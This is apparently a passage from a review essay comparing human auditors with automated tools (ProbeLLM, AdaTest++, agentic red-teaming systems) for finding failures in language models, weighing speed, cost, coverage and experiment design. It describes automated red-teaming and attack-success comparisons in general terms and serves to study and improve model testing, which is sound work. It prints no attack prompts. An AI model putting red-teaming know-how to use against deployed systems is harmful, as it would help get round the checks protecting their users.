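Human raters judged about 94% of the questions answerable and 94% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with the judging model in every case they checked. Wrong reference answers still create false failures, as they did with AdaTest's suggestions, and this matters most for strong models. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its tests on average in one experiment. If 6% of the reference answers were wrong, up to six of the 29 failures per hundred questions, about a fifth, could be false.

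The failure rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama may have written harder questions, but it is the weaker writer and may also have made more mistakes in the reference answers. Without a human check for each writer, a higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean the search was better.

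ProbeLLM can't handle questions without a known answer, which the paper leaves to future work. That excludes many of the cases that AdaTest++ users found difficult, such as whether a question-answering system should recommend a phone. ProbeLLM also can't determine whether a failure matters. One group of failures it found in GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a laboratory technique for studying molecules. A chemistry publisher might want to fix those failures immediately, but a travel company could safely ignore them.

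### What automation does better

Automated discovery's easiest advantage to demonstrate is speed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that an automated system ran 7,727 trials against a Llama model in about three hours (roughly 43 a minute), while AdaTest++ users saved 1.67 tests a minute. But the automated trials covered only 68 goals, an average of about 114 each, so many of the failures probably repeated one another. The system also reported 232 critical findings, which a person would still have to check. This is the developers' own case study, and its main result is how quickly the system can run tests.

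Automation is also cheap. ProbeLLM's average cost stayed below ten cents per question on every benchmark, so the 500 questions it used for each model cost less than $50. Rastogi and colleagues gave each AdaTest++ user a $50 voucher for an hour, in which the user saved about 50 tests. ProbeLLM therefore produced at least ten times as many tests for the money. But this comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing ProbeLLM's output, whereas the AdaTest++ users had already reviewed every test they saved. Paying someone to read all 500 questions would use up much of the saving.

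The evidence on coverage is harder to interpret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones on an online platform for attacking AI systems. Automation did best on challenges that rewarded systematic exploration, while manual users were faster on some that needed creative reasoning. However, only 5.2% of the 1,674 users chose to automate their attempts, and people who can write programs to do this are probably more skilled to begin with. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that such comparisons are difficult in general, because human skill varies widely and an automated attempt costs much less than a human one.

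People miss things, as CoDev showed by finding new kinds of bug in concepts that AdaTest's users had already finished. But a group can cover a lot even without help. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the students collectively found every category of failure both with and without AI help. With AI help, each student tried more approaches and more types of product, while the range of failure types barely changed. That broadening could be very useful to a company with one auditor, though it adds less when there are 71.

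Automation can also spare auditors some unpleasant work. They sometimes have to invent harmful situations and read disturbing replies, and a program can at least invent the situations for them.

### What people do better

The strongest argument for using people is that whether an output is a failure often depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer. For example, a shopping assistant's confident claim that a charger suits a certain laptop is harmless if true, but if the assistant has no basis for it, a buyer could waste money or damage the laptop. Four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about which findings to pursue. One started with the most common failures, another started with the most severe, and a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were.

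A company could write down its priorities and give them to a judging model. This would work well for clear rules, such as always escalating privacy failures, but somebody still has to write the rules and notice when a new kind of failure doesn't fit them.

People can also reject invalid tests, which may partly explain why TDG's unchecked paraphrases did harm and its hand-picked examples didn't. But people also misjudge, and about half of the hypotheses in Johnson and colleagues' photo study were wrong. For arithmetic, programming and many factual questions, running code or looking up the answer is often more reliable than asking a tired auditor.

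The people a model affects may know things that neither its developers nor a suggestion model would think of, as the role-played statements in AdaTest's political study suggested. A suggestion model can write in almost anyone's voice, but so could the role-playing participants, and they were often wrong. The studies in this section add little to that evidence because AdaTest++'s six users all worked for one technology company and the 71 students all took the same course.

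People affected by a model don't have to write every test themselves. Someone who speaks a dialect could supply ten real sentences and explain why the model misunderstands them, and a program could search for more. The speaker should also judge a sample of the results.

### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people alone, a machine alone, and people with a machine on the same target model and with the same budget. Park and colleagues do not test a machine alone. *ProbeLLM* compares automated methods with one another and uses people only to check the results. Mulla and colleagues include both manual and automated attempts, but the users set their own budgets.

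Whether a person or a program finds more failures could depend on how the budget is measured. In 12 minutes, a student in Park and colleagues' experiment sent about four messages, while a program running 43 trials a minute would send more than 500. Given equal time, the program would find more failures even if its success rate were a tenth of the student's. If the budget were an hour of a person's attention, including time spent checking results, the program would have to produce valid and varied failures to do better.

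A good experiment comparing people with automated discovery would fix the money and human time, and report what each condition used. Judges who didn't know which method found each failure would decide whether it was valid and which failures belonged to the same bug. The tasks should include some with known answers and some without, since the ranking of methods may well differ between them. Recruiting at least some auditors from the groups that use the system would also help. None of this is technically difficult, but paying enough skilled people for several hours each would cost far more than running another automated search.

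### Dividing the work

Until someone runs that experiment, existing studies offer some guidance on which tasks to automate. Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people material to think with and doing the thinking for them. The suggested messages mostly gave students material. Of the 71 students, 21 ignored the suggestions, 33 used only the suggestions, and 17 combined them with their own messages. The drafted reports came closer to doing the thinking for students, who submitted nearly all of them unchanged.

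Suggestions can still narrow a search. Six students said they had started to imitate the suggestions or felt constrained by them, and one practitioner worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages". Auditors who spent ten minutes writing tests before opening the suggestions would preserve some of their own ideas. A program can then try hundreds of variations of each idea.

An auditor should record a verdict before seeing the machine's, and then look at the disagreements. This order matters even more for judging results than for naming clusters. This detector also flagged 89% of exchanges, which gives an auditor little idea of where to look. Raising its threshold would save reading time, provided that someone regularly checks a random sample of the exchanges it no longer flags.

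Automation is well suited to rerunning old tests. After a fix, the practitioners wanted to replay the test that had exposed the failure, under the same conditions, to see whether the failure was gone. This requires recording the whole conversation and the versions of both the target model and the auditing agents. One practitioner already described the job as managing "the red teaming agents" instead of doing the testing. That job should include testing the agents, for example by giving the detector conversations that people have already judged and counting its errors.
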